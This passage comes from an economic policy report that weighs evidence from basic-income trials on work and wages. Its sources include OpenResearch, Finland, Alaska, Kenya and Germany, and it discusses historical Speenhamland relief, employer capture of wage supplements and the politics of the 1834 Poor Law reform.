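| Finland | €560 a month in place of unemployment benefit | 2,000 unemployed people; 173,000 others kept the old benefit | 2 years, 2017–18 | 1.5 more days of work in the first year, not significant; 6.6 more in the second |
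| Alaska | Usually $1,000–$2,000 a year | Nearly all residents; a weighted average of other states | Every year since 1982 | No change in employment; part-time work up 1.8 points |
| Kenya | About 15% of what a village normally spends | Every adult in some villages; other villages got nothing | 12 years, measured after almost 2 | No change in total work; less wage work and more self-employment |

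### Extra money on top of a low income

The OpenResearch trial in Texas and Illinois paid more per person than the other recent American trials with published results on work. Its 3,000 participants were 21 to 40 years old and had household incomes of no more than three times the official poverty line. Their households averaged $29,900 a year, so $1,000 a month was equal to about 40% of their income. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, found that the payments reduced the share of people with a job by about 4 percentage points. Their January 2026 revision puts the reduction at 4.1 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 7 points. The employment rate was 63% in the comparison group, which received $50 a month.

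That estimate combines surveys with employers' reports to state unemployment insurance agencies. The surveys alone show a fall of 2.3 points, while the employers' reports show a fall of 6.6 points. Employers' reports miss contract and gig work, but Vivalt and colleagues found no sign that recipients had moved into such jobs, so that omission probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

Mureithi cites the fall of 1.3 to 1.4 hours a week to challenge simplistic claims that unconditional payments make people unwilling to work. But that figure leaves out the recipients' partners, who cut their hours by about as much. Together, a recipient and partner worked 2.5 hours a week less, or 6%. Vivalt and colleagues had not planned to test partners' hours, and the result is not significant once they correct for the number of outcomes they examined. The evidence that household income fell is much stronger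 statistically, though the size of the fall is uncertain. They estimate it at about $3,200 a year, or 28 cents for each dollar of extra payment.

These responses are larger than older research would suggest. In the OpenResearch trial, each 1% of extra income reduced recipients' own hours by about 0.16%, well above the range that Hoynes and Rothstein assumed. At that rate, the UBI they considered, $12,000 per adult, would cut hours by about 5%, not counting any effect of the taxes that fund it.

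Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure. Vivalt and colleagues could rule out even small increases in time spent on childcare, job search or self-improvement. People in their twenties seem to have cut back on work the most, and some of them may have studied more, but the increase in education was not significant. Recipients also stayed out of work longer between jobs, for an average of 8.6 months compared with 7.8 in the comparison group. They did not find better jobs as a result. Their average hourly pay was 13 cents lower than the comparison group's, and the data rule out a gain of more than 58 cents. Recipients reported higher well-being in the first year, but the difference disappeared afterward.

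Some of this contrasts with Dauphin, where many residents who planned to work less mentioned family or study. The OpenResearch app data are a better guide to what people did, because many participants recorded their activities in 15-minute blocks, while people in Dauphin were giving reasons for joining a program.

People often cite the German pilot as evidence that a basic income does not reduce work. Jürgen Schupp, who led the research, told the campaign network UBIE in *Debunking the social hammock myth* that recipients neither withdrew from the labor market nor significantly reduced their hours. *Basic income and labor supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) compared 107 of the pilot's recipients with people who were similar on 28 characteristics. All participants lived alone and were 21 to 40 years old, and nearly all had jobs at the start.

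Recipients in the German trial worked 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, almost exactly the American figure. Both German groups were working more than before the trial, but recipients' hours had risen by less. Because the trial had so few recipients, the 95% range runs from about 3.3 hours less to 0.6 hours more. The estimated effect on employment is close to zero, but the range extends about 5 percentage points in either direction and includes the 4.1-point fall that OpenResearch found. The German trial is good evidence against a mass exit from work, but it is too small to show that a payment of this size has no effect.

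The same cut in hours also cost the government more in Germany than in the United States. Bernhard and colleagues estimate that taxes and social insurance contributions fell by about 7.5% of the money paid out, though this estimate is also imprecise. The loss was smaller in the OpenResearch trial, about 4%, because low-income Americans pay little tax on their earnings.

Smaller American payments generally had less effect. A program in Chelsea, Massachusetts, paid $400 a month for less than a year, and another paid new mothers $333 a month for six years. Neither study found a significant effect on employment. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counts at least 122 American pilots between 2017 and 2025. Thirty were randomized trials with published results on employment, and on average the payments raised the share of people with a job by 0.8 percentage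 points. But 26 of the 30 had fewer than 500 recipients, so their individual results are very noisy. Corinth and Mayhew analyze the four larger trials separately.

*Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026), a review of more than 40 pilots by the advocacy group Economic Security Project, concludes that cash strengthens employment. It reports that full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of programs. However, the review mixes randomized trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts, and an increase in work among recipients shows little about the effect of the payments without a comparison group. In the OpenResearch trial's surveys, for example, the share of recipients with a job rose from 58% before the payments to about 72% during them, but employment in the $50 comparison group rose even more, from 59% to 74%.

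### Replacing a benefit that had a taper

In January 2017, Finland's government replaced the flat-rate unemployment benefit of 2,000 randomly chosen people with a payment of €560 a month, roughly what the benefit had paid after tax. Recipients gained financially only if they found work, because the new payment continued in full, while the old benefit fell by 50 cents for each euro earned above €300 a month. They also no longer had to look for a job.

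Verho, Hämäläinen and Kanninen (2021), in *Removing Welfare Traps*, calculated how the Finnish basic income experiment changed the reward for working. A typical person who took a job at €2,000 a month lost 65.5% of the pay to taxes and reduced benefits under the old rules, and 42.5% under the experiment. Taking the job raised the person's income by about €1,150 a month instead of €690. VATT's *The Finnish basic income experiment*, a summary by the government research institute that helped run the evaluation, describes the improvement in incentives as larger than any realistic national policy could provide.

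Even so, employment hardly changed in the first year. Recipients worked 1.5 days more than the comparison group, which averaged 49 days, and the 95% range runs from 2.3 days less to 5.4 days more. In the second year they worked 6.6 days more than the comparison group, a small but statistically significant difference. But in January 2018 the government began to cut benefits by about 5% for unemployed people who had not done enough work or training in the previous quarter. The rule covered about two-thirds of the comparison group and slightly less than half of the recipients, according to Social Europe's *Basic income*. It would have hidden part of the payment's effect if it pushed people into jobs, or exaggerated the effect if it pushed them into training that kept them from taking jobs.

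Single mothers on Mincome had also moved to a lower taper, and they worked much more. The lower taper may have done little for many of the Finnish recipients because, as Verho and colleagues suggest, they could not get the jobs that had become more rewarding. Long-term unemployment was common among them, and a third had only a basic education. Their incentive to work improved most at wages of around €2,000 a month, which they may not have been able to earn.

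Paycheck Plus, a recent trial of a wage supplement, had a modest positive effect on employment. It offered low-paid Americans without dependent children a larger version of the EITC, which pays such workers very little. Vivalt and colleagues, citing the published evaluations, report that it raised employment by 2 to 3 percentage points in New York in its second and third years, and by a statistically insignificant 1 point in Atlanta. Earnings did not change significantly in either city. Theory predicts that a supplement of this kind will raise employment.

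### Paying everyone in a place

Alaska's dividend goes to children as well as adults, so almost nobody in the state can serve as a comparison group. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, therefore compared Alaska with a "synthetic" Alaska, a weighted average of other states chosen to match its employment and workforce before the dividend began in 1982. In later years, employment was 0.1 percentage points higher in Alaska than in the synthetic version, which is effectively no difference. The share of people in part-time jobs was 1.8 percentage points higher. The data can't show whether this is because some full-time workers cut their hours or because people without a job took part-time work.

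The dividend is small, but a family received about $3,900 a year on average. Jones and Marinescu calculate from a study of lottery winners that this much extra income should have reduced employment by about 1.7 points. They think local spending offset much of this reduction, because people who receive dividends buy more from shops and restaurants, which then hire. Earlier studies of how spending affects local jobs suggest a gain of about 1 point, which would leave a net fall of 0.7.

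Differences across industries partly support this explanation. Employment seems to have fallen in industries that sell mainly outside the state and so gain little from local spending, and barely changed in industries that serve local customers. Another study that Jones and Marinescu cite used changes in the dividend and differences in family size to compare Alaskans with one another, and found that people worked less when they received more. This is consistent with labor supply falling and higher labor demand offsetting the fall.

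Alaska is only one state, though, and its oil industry was expanding just before the payments began, so the synthetic Alaska could be a poor match for reasons unrelated to the dividend. The spending effect would also be weaker in most other places, because Alaska pays the dividend from an investment fund rather than from a tax on residents' wages. If a government taxed some residents to pay others, part of the extra spending would only replace spending by the people who paid the tax.

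The Kenyan payments also came from outside the local economy. The charity GiveDirectly promised every adult in some villages a regular income for 12 years. Other villages got either the same payments for two years, a lump sum worth the same as the two-year payments, or nothing. The sample covers 14,474 households in 295 villages, according to *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that runs trials of anti-poverty programs.

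Banerjee, Faye and colleagues (2023), in *Universal Basic Income*, report that total household work had not changed after almost two years of the 12-year payments. People worked fewer hours for wages on farms and slightly more in their own businesses. The number of non-farm businesses rose by 25%, with most of the growth in shops. Workers from outside the villages seem to have taken over the farm jobs, and wages rose. Two of the researchers are unpaid directors of GiveDirectly, but the team registered its main outcomes in advance, which limits its room to choose favorable results.

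Cash payments are unlikely to have the same effect in a rich country. Many Kenyan villagers could not borrow enough to open a shop, and the payments let them open one. OpenResearch's recipients became more interested in starting a business but were barely more likely to start one. Typical new businesses printed T-shirts or ran a vending machine in an apartment block.

### How long people expect the money to last

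The Kenyan trial is a rare test of whether people respond differently when payments are promised for longer. At the time of the survey, adults in the 12-year and two-year groups had received about the same amount, but only the 12-year group expected much more. Businesses grew more in the 12-year villages, although the evidence is borderline. Total work did not change in either group. At least among poor farming households, the length of the promise therefore seems to have affected investment more than the amount of work.

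Lottery winners provide evidence from richer countries. A large prize can raise a person's income for life, and chance decides which players win. According to Jones and Marinescu, reliable studies of lottery winners and of the 1970s experiments find that a 10% increase in unearned income reduces earnings by about 1%. An American study that Vivalt and colleagues cite found that roughly half the response came from people stopping work altogether, and that higher-income winners cut back more. But lottery players are not typical of the people a guarantee would support, and most winners get the money all at once.

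OpenResearch's recipients seem to have used nearly all of their money as it arrived, to buy things or to work less. To compare a prize with a monthly payment, economists usually assume that people spread a windfall over the rest of their lives. Under the usual assumptions, the recipients would have saved about 90% of the money and spent only about $95 a month more than the comparison group.

Recipients in the trial treated the three years of payments as ordinary income, and for each dollar they received, they cut their earnings by about as much as lottery winners did. If they had instead spread the money over a lifetime, the trial would have measured their response to only about a tenth of the payment, and the response to a permanent payment might be ten times larger. Because they did not, the response to a permanent payment might be larger than in the trial, but probably not many times larger.

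Some doubt remains because, as in the 1970s experiments, participants knew that the payments would end. OpenResearch's recipients searched for jobs more actively in the final year, and the gap in employment seemed to narrow. Jones and Marinescu also mention a study that found no reduction in work among the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians, whose members receive a permanent share of casino profits.

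### Taxes and the next generation

Donors or outside funds financed most of these payments, and even Finland left its tax rates unchanged for the experiment. The trials therefore do not measure the substitution effect of the taxes a national UBI would need.

Diego Daruich and Raquel Fernández modelled the longer-term effects of such taxes in *Universal Basic Income: A Dynamic Assessment*. In their simulated US economy, every household receives a tax-funded yearly income at the poverty line. Parents decide how much to invest in their children's skills, and young people decide whether to go to college. Most adults alive when the policy begins would vote for it, especially older workers without a degree. But higher taxes make skills less rewarding, so later generations acquire fewer of them and earn less. Tax rates then have to rise further, and people born later would be better off without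 the policy.

The result depends on assumptions about how families respond to taxes over decades, which no pilot has tested. But it shows that a small effect on work in a three-year trial is compatible with a large effect over two generations. The effect on children could also be positive if parents spend the money on them. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents in the OpenResearch trial spent more on their children and reported supervising them more closely. They also reported more stress and more developmental difficulties in their children, perhaps because they were paying closer attention. Educational outcomes did not improve substantially, but three years is too short to show what the children will earn as adults.

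### No results for displaced workers

None of these trials selected people because a machine or program had taken their work, and none took place during a lasting fall in labor demand. OpenResearch made its payments while wages for low-paid workers were rising rapidly. The German pilot excluded anyone who had been unemployed for more than a year. The Finnish trial enrolled unemployed people, but employment was rising in both of its groups.

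The trials therefore measure how much people cut back on work when most of them could find jobs. They can't show whether displaced workers would use a guarantee to retrain, move or wait for a job that never comes. California Policy Lab's *AI and the Future of Work* notes that very little is known about how well existing American social insurance programs would handle displacement by AI.

The closest case to AI labor displacement is Kenya during the Covid-19 pandemic, when businesses lost their customers. J-PAL reports that the slump wiped out the income recipients had gained from their new businesses, but the payments still modestly reduced hunger and depression. They protected people's living standards better than they protected their businesses. However, the slump was temporary, and villagers could expect their customers to return.

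In March 2026 two American nonprofits began sending $1,000 a month to people who had lost jobs, pay or opportunities to AI. BIEN (2026), a network that promotes basic income, reports that this program, the AI Dividend, will pay 25 to 50 people for a year. The program has no published results on work yet. A trial with 50 recipients could only measure the effect on employment to within about 7 percentage points in either direction, even if its comparison group were as large and well matched as the German trial's.

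## Whether employers captured the money by paying less

Even if nobody works less, employers can capture a public payment by cutting wages. Calnitsky recounts that in 1971, while planning Mincome, Manitoba premier Ed Schreyer asked whether employers would "hold back on wage increases" once the government was supplementing pay. Critics had made the same complaint about Speenhamland for more than a century, and some economists now make it about the EITC. Others expect the opposite, because people who have an income without a job can refuse bad jobs, so employers have to offer more.

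### When a wage cut costs the worker nothing

With a 100% taper, a low-paid worker loses nothing from a wage cut, because the public payment rises by the same amount. With a lower taper, the worker bears part of the cut, and with a UBI, the worker bears all of it.

A full taper lets employers pay less only if something else keeps people at work, because workers would have the same income without the job. In English parishes, overseers kept men at work by refusing relief to those they suspected of shirking. The full taper and this work requirement together made it possible for farmers to shift part of their wage bill onto the parish.

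Calnitsky describes three ways a guarantee without a work requirement could raise pay. Workers can bargain harder with their employer because they can afford to quit. Applicants can hold out for a better offer. Some workers quit or cut their hours, which makes labor scarcer and raises pay for the rest, so the fall in hours that worries a finance ministry may be the reason other low-paid workers earn more.

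### Marx, Engels and Polanyi on farm wages

Engels wrote that farmers "naturally wanted as much as possible" of their workers' upkeep to come from the poor rates, so topping up wages led to further cuts. Marx wrote in *Capital* that farmers and landlords had paid labourers less than the minimum and made up the balance through relief. Block and Somers illustrate this with a farmer who pays 8s. a week while the parish adds 4s. to bring the family's income to 12s. Once he understands the rule, he pays 7s. and the parish adds 5s. In principle, he could keep cutting the wage until he paid almost nothing.

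Polanyi blamed low wages on the ban on unions, presumably because organized labourers could have lived on relief while they held out for higher pay. He also believed that the allowances kept labourers from organizing, because the complicated mixture of wages and relief hid their real position from them.

Parliament repealed the ban on unions in 1824, so comparing wages before and after gives a rough check on Polanyi's argument. The statistician Arthur Bowley's index of farm wages was 53 in 1790, 105 in 1812, 72 in 1824 and 79 in 1834. The rise after 1824 fits the argument, but few farm labourers joined unions even then, and wages might have recovered from the postwar slump anyway.

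Bowley's figures show that farm wages almost doubled between 1790 and 1812, just when parishes were first adopting bread scales, so allowances did not simply drive wages down. But they could still have kept wages lower than they would otherwise have been. Wilkinson (2001), in *The Theory and Practice of Wage Subsidisation*, argues that allowances weakened labourers' demands for higher pay during the wartime boom, so that labourers got through the years of high prices but did not share in the profits.

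Wilkinson also cites a parliamentary committee's 1824 report that wages were substantially higher in the North, where allowances were less common. This is weak evidence that allowances lowered wages, because northern farmers had to compete with factories for workers, and parishes had more reason to top up wages where they were already low.

Wilkinson describes how labourers also lost. Parishes refused relief to people who owned property, so a labourer with a scrap of land had to compete for work with men the parish subsidized. Some sold their land to qualify. Labourers who received allowances were also at risk, because once their wages had fallen below the guarantee, their income depended on the parish not lowering the guarantee. By 1830 the guarantee for a family of four was worth five loaves a week, down from seven and a half under the 1795 scale. If farmers had by then cut wages because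 they expected the parish to make up the difference, the labourers bore the loss.

### Competition between farms

Block and Somers doubt that farmers could cut wages whenever they liked. Farmers competed for the most skilled and energetic men, and labourers changed employers often. A farmer who paid less than his neighbours would have been left with the worst workers. Even if all the farmers in a parish agreed to pay less, their men could often walk to a farm in the next parish. Block and Somers accept that employers could impose cuts in a slump, when every farm needed fewer men.

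Low pay can be expensive for an employer. Emanuel and Harrington (2026) studied a large American company that introduced a minimum wage of $15 an hour. In its warehouses, a raise of $1 an hour, or 5.5%, halved the number of workers who left. Absences fell by 18.6%, and workers moved 5.7% more boxes an hour, which was enough to cover the raise.

Those warehouse workers, however, kept their raise, whereas the father of three at Stradbroke, whose wage was far below his guarantee, would have gained nothing by moving to a farm that paid a shilling more. Competition between farms protected only labourers whose income still depended on their wage, though these were probably the majority. If a farmer had cut everyone's pay by a shilling, his unmarried men would have lost the full shilling and had good reason to leave.

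Thaxted counted every man's wage as 8s., so a labourer whose farmer paid him 7s. would have been left a shilling short. This also made it harder for any one farmer to shift wages onto the parish. The rule could not have stopped all the farmers from cutting wages together, because the overseers would presumably have lowered their figure if the ordinary wage fell.

Farmers could coordinate most easily in "closed" parishes, where a few large landowners controlled the land, the housing and the relief. One historian classes a quarter of Oxfordshire's parishes as fully closed in 1831. Elsewhere, Block and Somers point out, small farmers, craftsmen and shopkeepers paid part of the poor rate and had no reason to subsidize the wages a large farmer paid. But these smaller ratepayers often had little say in the vestry. Block and Somers's objections are most convincing for the years before 1813. After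 that, rural England had more labourers than work, at least in winter, and Block and Somers agree that employers could cut pay under those conditions.

### Winter wages at the neighbours' expense

Boyer thinks farmers gained from relief without making their labourers poorer. In his model, which Clark and Page summarize, farmers had to offer labourers enough over a whole year to stop them from leaving for the towns. Farmers could pay all of it as wages, or lay men off in winter and let the parish support them. Layoffs were cheaper for farmers because other people paid part of the poor rate. The main losers were house owners, smallholders who hired nobody, and the owners of tithes, who could collect as much as a fifth of a parish's rental income.

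In Boyer's model, the labourer's yearly income is the same with or without poor relief, and the farmer gains at the expense of other ratepayers. He gains only where labour is worth very little for part of the year, so grain parishes should have spent more on relief than livestock parishes. Boyer found that spending was higher in parishes with more seasonal work and in those where farmers made up a larger share of ratepayers.

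Clark and Page are not persuaded by Boyer's model. In their sample of 787 parishes, counties with more land under crops did not spend more on relief after controlling for region, wages and the share of men in farming. Relief in towns followed the same regional pattern as relief in the countryside, although farm layoffs can't explain much of the relief in towns. Boyer's model may well describe what farmers did in grain parishes, but it does not explain why relief was so generous across the South East as a whole.

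### Rents after the 1834 reform

In 1834 Parliament limited relief for able-bodied people to those who would enter a workhouse. Spending fell mainly where it had been high. In parishes that had spent more than £0.60 per person, the average fell from £1.07 to £0.68, while in the others it fell only from £0.42 to £0.40. Clark and Page used this difference to test who had gained from the old system.

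Their test uses farm rents. A tenant farmer paid the poor rate as well as his rent. If the rate fell by £1 and nothing else changed, he could afford £1 more in rent, and competition for farms would let the landlord collect it. If he also had to pay higher wages, he could afford less. In simplified form, the test is:

change in rent = a + b × change in poor rates

Clark and Page divide both changes by the value of the parish's land to compare parishes of different sizes. The constant a measures the general movement of rents, and each account of the Old Poor Law implies a different value of b.

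| Value of b | Effect on rents of £1 less relief | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Below −1 | Rise by more than £1 | Relief had discouraged work or investment, as the Royal Commission believed |
| −1 | Rise by £1 | Relief had moved money from landowners to the poor and done nothing else, as Blaug's account implies |
| Between −1 and 0 | Rise by less than £1 | Relief had partly replaced wages, and farmers now had to pay more |
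| Above 0 | Fall | Relief had fully replaced wages, and other ratepayers had covered part of the cost, as in Boyer's model |

Rents fall in Boyer's case because farmers lose their neighbours' contribution to poor relief. If farmers paid four-fifths of the poor rate, a £1 cut in relief would save them 16s. in tax but add £1 to their wage bill. They would be 4s. worse off, and the rent they could afford would fall by the same amount.

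Clark and Page's main estimate, from 2,207 rural parishes, is that each £1 saved on relief raised rents by about 5s. (a coefficient of −0.25). They think the most plausible reason rents didn't rise by the full £1 is that farmers had to raise wages to make up for the lost relief. If the other 15s. all went into wages, labourers as a group had been gaining only about a quarter of what the parish paid them, because without relief their employers would have paid them the other three quarters in wages.

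The estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of 0.33 and a 95% range from about −0.89 to 0.39. The working paper marks it as statistically significant, but it is less than one standard error from zero. The range excludes the heavy losses that the Royal Commission described and, narrowly, a pure transfer. It is consistent with relief having replaced wages by almost all of its value or by only about a tenth, and with Boyer's prediction that rents would fall.

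The result also depends heavily on the controls, which cover county, population density, the share of men working on farms, and the enclosure of common land. Without them the estimate is −1.04, almost exactly what a pure transfer would produce. The estimate with controls is more credible because it compares parishes within the same county, while the one without them would also reflect anything else that made southern and northern rents diverge in the 1830s. But these few controls change the estimate so much that adding an omitted one could change it again.

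Both estimates use a parish's earlier spending to predict how much the reform reduced its spending. Clark and Page do this because a growing town nearby could have lowered relief and raised rents at the same time, which would make the cuts look more valuable to landlords than they were. Without this step, the estimates are −0.15 with no controls and 0.30 with controls.

The rent data are another weakness. No parish totals exist from before the reform, so Clark and Page estimated each parish's rent from an average of two or three plots. Some of their 1842 rents came from leases signed as early as 1835, when few farmers could have known how far relief would fall. This would make rents look less responsive than they were, and so exaggerate the share of relief that had replaced wages.

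All these figures come from the 2008 working paper. In the 2019 version, published in *Cliometrica*, Clark and Page also adjusted the early rents for plot size, because small plots cost more per acre. They again found no evidence of the social costs the reformers claimed.

Clark and Page also tested whether cutting relief drove some labourers away, as it should have if relief had given them more than they could earn elsewhere. They found no statistically significant effect in 6,948 rural parishes. Their best estimate is that a cut worth 5% of local wages, about twice the average cut, reduced a parish's population by 0.7% over the decade. This result would be expected if farmers replaced the lost relief with wages or winter work, or if most of the relief had gone to old and sick people, who could not have moved to find a job.

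These results count strongly against the Royal Commission's claim that relief was ruining the rural economy. They partly support the view that relief subsidized wages, which the Commission's critics on the left also held. But Clark and Page did not observe what farmers paid their workers after the reform. Higher weekly wages would favour Marx's account and more winter jobs would favour Boyer's, but rents can't distinguish between the two.

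### What Dauphin's employers reported

Mincome's researchers surveyed employers as well as families. They sent questionnaires to every business in Dauphin and in seven other Manitoba towns in November 1974, before the payments began, and again in late August 1975. Nobody analyzed the answers until Calnitsky found them in an archive.

| Measure | Dauphin | Other towns |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly wage in advertised jobs | Up 22% | No change |
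| Median hourly wage of new hires | Up 18% | Up 12% |
| Firms that had received job applications | 54%, then 42% | About 55% both times |
| Firms that had hired nobody in four months | 56%, then 73% | 63%, then 61% |
| New hires per firm in four months | 1.94, then 1.10 | 1.41, then 1.39 |

Pay rose and applications fell, as they would if fewer people were willing to take the jobs on offer. The rise in pay counts against weaker demand from employers, which could also have reduced hiring but should have lowered wages. One employer complained that applicants were "not willing to train at reduced salary". None of this looks like a subsidy to employers. Mincome's design helps explain why, since workers lost half of any wage cut and could quit without losing the guarantee.

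The size of the effect is much less certain. Only about one questionnaire in five came back usable, and many firms had no vacancies to report, so the wage figures depend on few answers. Calnitsky gives no margins of error. The median could also have risen without any firm raising its pay, if the worst-paid vacancies disappeared.

A 22% rise is also hard to reconcile with how little labor Dauphin seems to have lost. If participation across the town fell by only about 2 points, wages must have been extremely sensitive to a small shortage, unless the shortage was concentrated in low-paid jobs. The 6-point gain for people firms actually hired is easier to believe.

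Trials that paid scattered individuals provide less support for the idea that cash gives workers bargaining power. OpenResearch's recipients did not earn higher hourly pay. In Germany, Bernhard and colleagues found that the payments did not change how often people moved between jobs or found work. They also show that theory can't settle the question, because a basic income can benefit either workers or employers in standard models of job search. Workers may also take their gains as better conditions instead of higher pay. Wages did rise in the Kenyan villages where every adult received payments, which suggests that wages depend more on how scarce labor is in the whole community than on whether one applicant can afford to wait for a better offer.

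Employers' lobbying is some evidence of whether they expected an income guarantee to let them pay less. In 1970 the US Congress considered the Family Assistance Plan, President Nixon's proposal for an income guarantee for families. A representative from Georgia warned, "There's not going to be anybody left to roll these wheelbarrows." According to Calnitsky, the US Chamber of Commerce, which spoke for many small firms with large wage bills, opposed the plan because it lacked a work requirement. The National Association of Manufacturers would support it only if the work requirement was strong and people involved in labor disputes could not claim. Firms that expected a guarantee to let them cut wages would have had less reason to object to one without a work requirement.

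### How much of a tax credit employers keep

The EITC should have the opposite effect on wages, because it draws more people into work. In a simple competitive market, the share that employers keep is:

employers' share = s / (s + d)

Here s is the percentage rise in labor supply when take-home pay rises by 1%, and d is the percentage fall in labor demand when wages rise by 1%. If s is 0.5 and d is 1, employers keep a third of the supplement. The formula implies that employers keep a larger share of a supplement when it is more effective at bringing people into jobs.

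In *Is the EITC Equivalent to an NIT?*, Rothstein (2009) extended this formula to a labor market with many kinds of workers. He used American data from the early 1990s to simulate a small expansion of the EITC and a negative income tax of similar cost for families with children. The table shows who gains and loses for each dollar the government spends, counting the value of free time as well as income.

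| Group | EITC | Negative income tax |
|---|---|---|
| Women with children | +$0.83 | +$1.32 |
| Women without children | −$0.18 | +$0.23 |
| Employers of low-skilled women | +$0.36 | −$0.55 |

Under the negative income tax, mothers gain more than the government spends, because some women work less, which forces employers to raise wages. Under the EITC, employers capture 55 cents of each dollar that goes to single mothers. Childless single women lose almost as much as single mothers gain because, like Wilkinson's labourers with a scrap of land, they compete for the same jobs and accept the same lower wages but do not receive the supplement.

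These results come from simulations and depend on how strongly Rothstein assumed workers and employers respond to wages. If the EITC draws fewer mothers into work than he assumed, employers keep less of it. The model also leaves out the taxes that would pay for either program.

A minimum wage limits how much employers can capture, because a firm that already pays the minimum can't legally pay less. Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *The Earned Income Tax Credit* (2015) argues that the EITC and a minimum wage work best together, although opponents of minimum wages often present the credit as a better alternative. In a review of this research, Wodicka and Marinescu (2026) say that employers may capture part of the credit where no wage floor binds. Berkshire's magistrates took a greater risk of employer capture in 1795, when they promised to supplement wages but refused to fix them.

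Later researchers agree that wage supplements affect people who don't receive them, but not on how much of the money employers keep. Watson (2021), in *The General Equilibrium Incidence of the Earned Income Tax Credit*, allowed for effects throughout the economy and found economically meaningful spillovers in every case studied, including the credit's expansions in 1993 and 2009.

The most detailed recent evidence on how firms respond comes from Italy. In May 2014 employers there began adding €80 a month to the pay of employees who earned between €8,000 and €26,000 a year, and the government covered the cost. Zurla (2024), in *Firm-Level Incidence of Earned Income Tax Credits*, compared firms where a very large share of workers qualified with firms where the share was somewhat smaller. In the more exposed firms, eligible workers' annual earnings fell by about 2%, or €272, relative to those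 of eligible workers in the less exposed firms. This was a little under 30% of the €960 yearly credit. The loss fell more on existing employees, who got smaller raises and fewer promotions, than on new hires. Workers who earned slightly too much to qualify also lost earnings.

The 30% is a difference between two groups of firms, not the share of the money that Italian employers captured overall. In an April 2024 draft, Zurla reported no effect on gross earnings across the whole labor market. Italian employers knew which of their workers received the credit because they paid it out themselves. American employers usually don't know who gets the EITC, but an English farmer who sat on the vestry would have known which of his men had an allowance.

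Paying employers directly can be worse for workers. American firms can claim the Work Opportunity Tax Credit when they hire people from certain disadvantaged groups. UW-Madison's *Tax credit meant to help struggling workers mostly helps employers* describes a study that used two decades of Wisconsin records to compare food-aid recipients who were eligible for the credit with similar recipients who were not. The study found no sign that the credit increased hiring or raised wages, and Arnold Ventures' *The Work Opportunity Tax Credit Does Not Work to Increase Opportunity* describes the money as a windfall for businesses. The roundsman system had the same weakness, since farmers got cheap labour from the parish even when they would have hired the men anyway.

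### Speenhamland as a warning about automation

In *Speenhamland, automation and the basic income*, Pitts, Lombardozzi and Warner (2017) use this history to warn against basic income as a response to automation. They accept that historians have largely refuted the claim that relief made people idle, but they think historians have less clearly refuted the claim that it subsidized low pay and weakened workers' bargaining power.

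Pitts and colleagues' main example is the hand-loom weavers, whose work the power loom gradually took over. Following Marx, they argue that parish relief let employers pay weavers less than they needed to live on. Cheap weavers gave employers less reason to buy machines, so the weavers spent decades competing with power looms for less and less money. Pitts and colleagues expect a basic income to have a similar effect. Employers would automate well-paid jobs first and keep low-paid workers on, because a person who could just get by with the payment would cost less than a robot. They therefore want any basic income to come with stronger unions, as Polanyi's argument would suggest.

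The history supports only part of this. The Berkshire magistrates were responding mainly to the price of bread, and most hand-loom weavers lived in northern textile districts where relief was low. In 1831 Lancashire spent less than a quarter as much per head on relief as Sussex. Marx quotes a report that the poor rates were keeping the hand loom in competition with the power loom, so some weavers must have received allowances. But so little money seems unlikely to have sustained a whole trade for decades.

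Southern farmers bought threshing machines even in counties where labour was cheap and relief was generous, and the relief may have encouraged them to. A subsidy can delay automation by making workers cheaper to keep, but it can also speed it up by making them cheaper to dismiss.

The comparison with a basic income is weaker still. A parish allowance usually grew when a labourer's wage fell, and he could lose it by refusing work, but neither is true of a basic income. Pitts and colleagues also cite Boyer, but in Boyer's model the farmers' gain came from other ratepayers, not from the labourers. Their warning fits wage supplements much better, and Wilkinson had already applied it to Britain's tax credits for working families in 2001.

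Their argument is stronger for a payment too small to live on. People with no better job available might use it to stay in a dying trade for wages they could not otherwise live on. A larger payment would let them quit, but quitting raises wages only if the employer still needs a person to do the work. A weaver who held out for a higher rate could not get more than it cost to weave the same cloth on a power loom.

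## Why some guarantees kept public support and others were ended

Evidence about work and wages has rarely decided whether a program survived. Parliament ended the Old Poor Law after reading a report whose main claims historians have since largely rejected. The US Senate blocked an income guarantee before most of the experiments had produced results. In both cases, a group with the power to end or block the program did not think it was fair.

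Public support for a guarantee could depend on how many people are eligible, whether voters think the recipients deserve help, or who pays for it. These explanations often lead to the same prediction, so the most useful cases are those where their predictions differ.

### Landowners and the Act of 1834

Boyer notes in an essay for Econlib that the Old Poor Law suited the farmers who controlled most vestries, where large property holders had up to six votes each. The Royal Commission complained in its report that farmers could dismiss and rehire labourers "according to their daily or even hourly want of them".

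Nassau Senior and Edwin Chadwick, who wrote the report, warned that landowners would eventually pay for this. A tenant farmer whose taxes rose and whose men worked badly could leave when his lease ended, or demand a lower rent. Senior and Chadwick claimed to have found many parishes where rents had fallen by half or more. Clark and Page's figures suggest that relief did far less damage, but nobody had those figures in 1834. Landowners dominated Parliament, and farm labourers could not vote for it. The Swing riots had also shown that generous relief did not guarantee an end to rural unrest.

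Malthus and the economist David Ricardo had wanted to abolish relief gradually. Senior and Chadwick wanted to keep it for people in danger of starving, but in conditions worse than those of the poorest independent labourer, a principle they called "less eligibility". Able-bodied people would get help only in a workhouse. According to The Victorian Web, a man who claimed relief had to bring his whole family, and the workhouse then separated them. England still had a guarantee against starvation, but few people with any alternative would use it. The wage supplement was supposed to disappear, since a labourer could not live in a workhouse and keep his farm job.

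The Act also changed who made the decisions. Three commissioners in London began grouping the parishes into unions, each with a board of guardians. Chapman's *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2020) describes how the rules favoured landowners. One person could cast up to six votes as a property's owner and six more as its occupier, and magistrates sat on the board without standing for election. Anyone who had received relief in the past year could not vote. Landowners also influenced the unions' boundaries. Higginbotham's *The 1834 Poor Law Amendment Act* gives the example of Potterspury in Northamptonshire, where the Duke of Grafton owned all or part of eight of the union's eleven parishes.

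Real relief spending per person fell 43% between 1831 and 1841, and Boyer attributes part of the fall to the farmers' loss of power.

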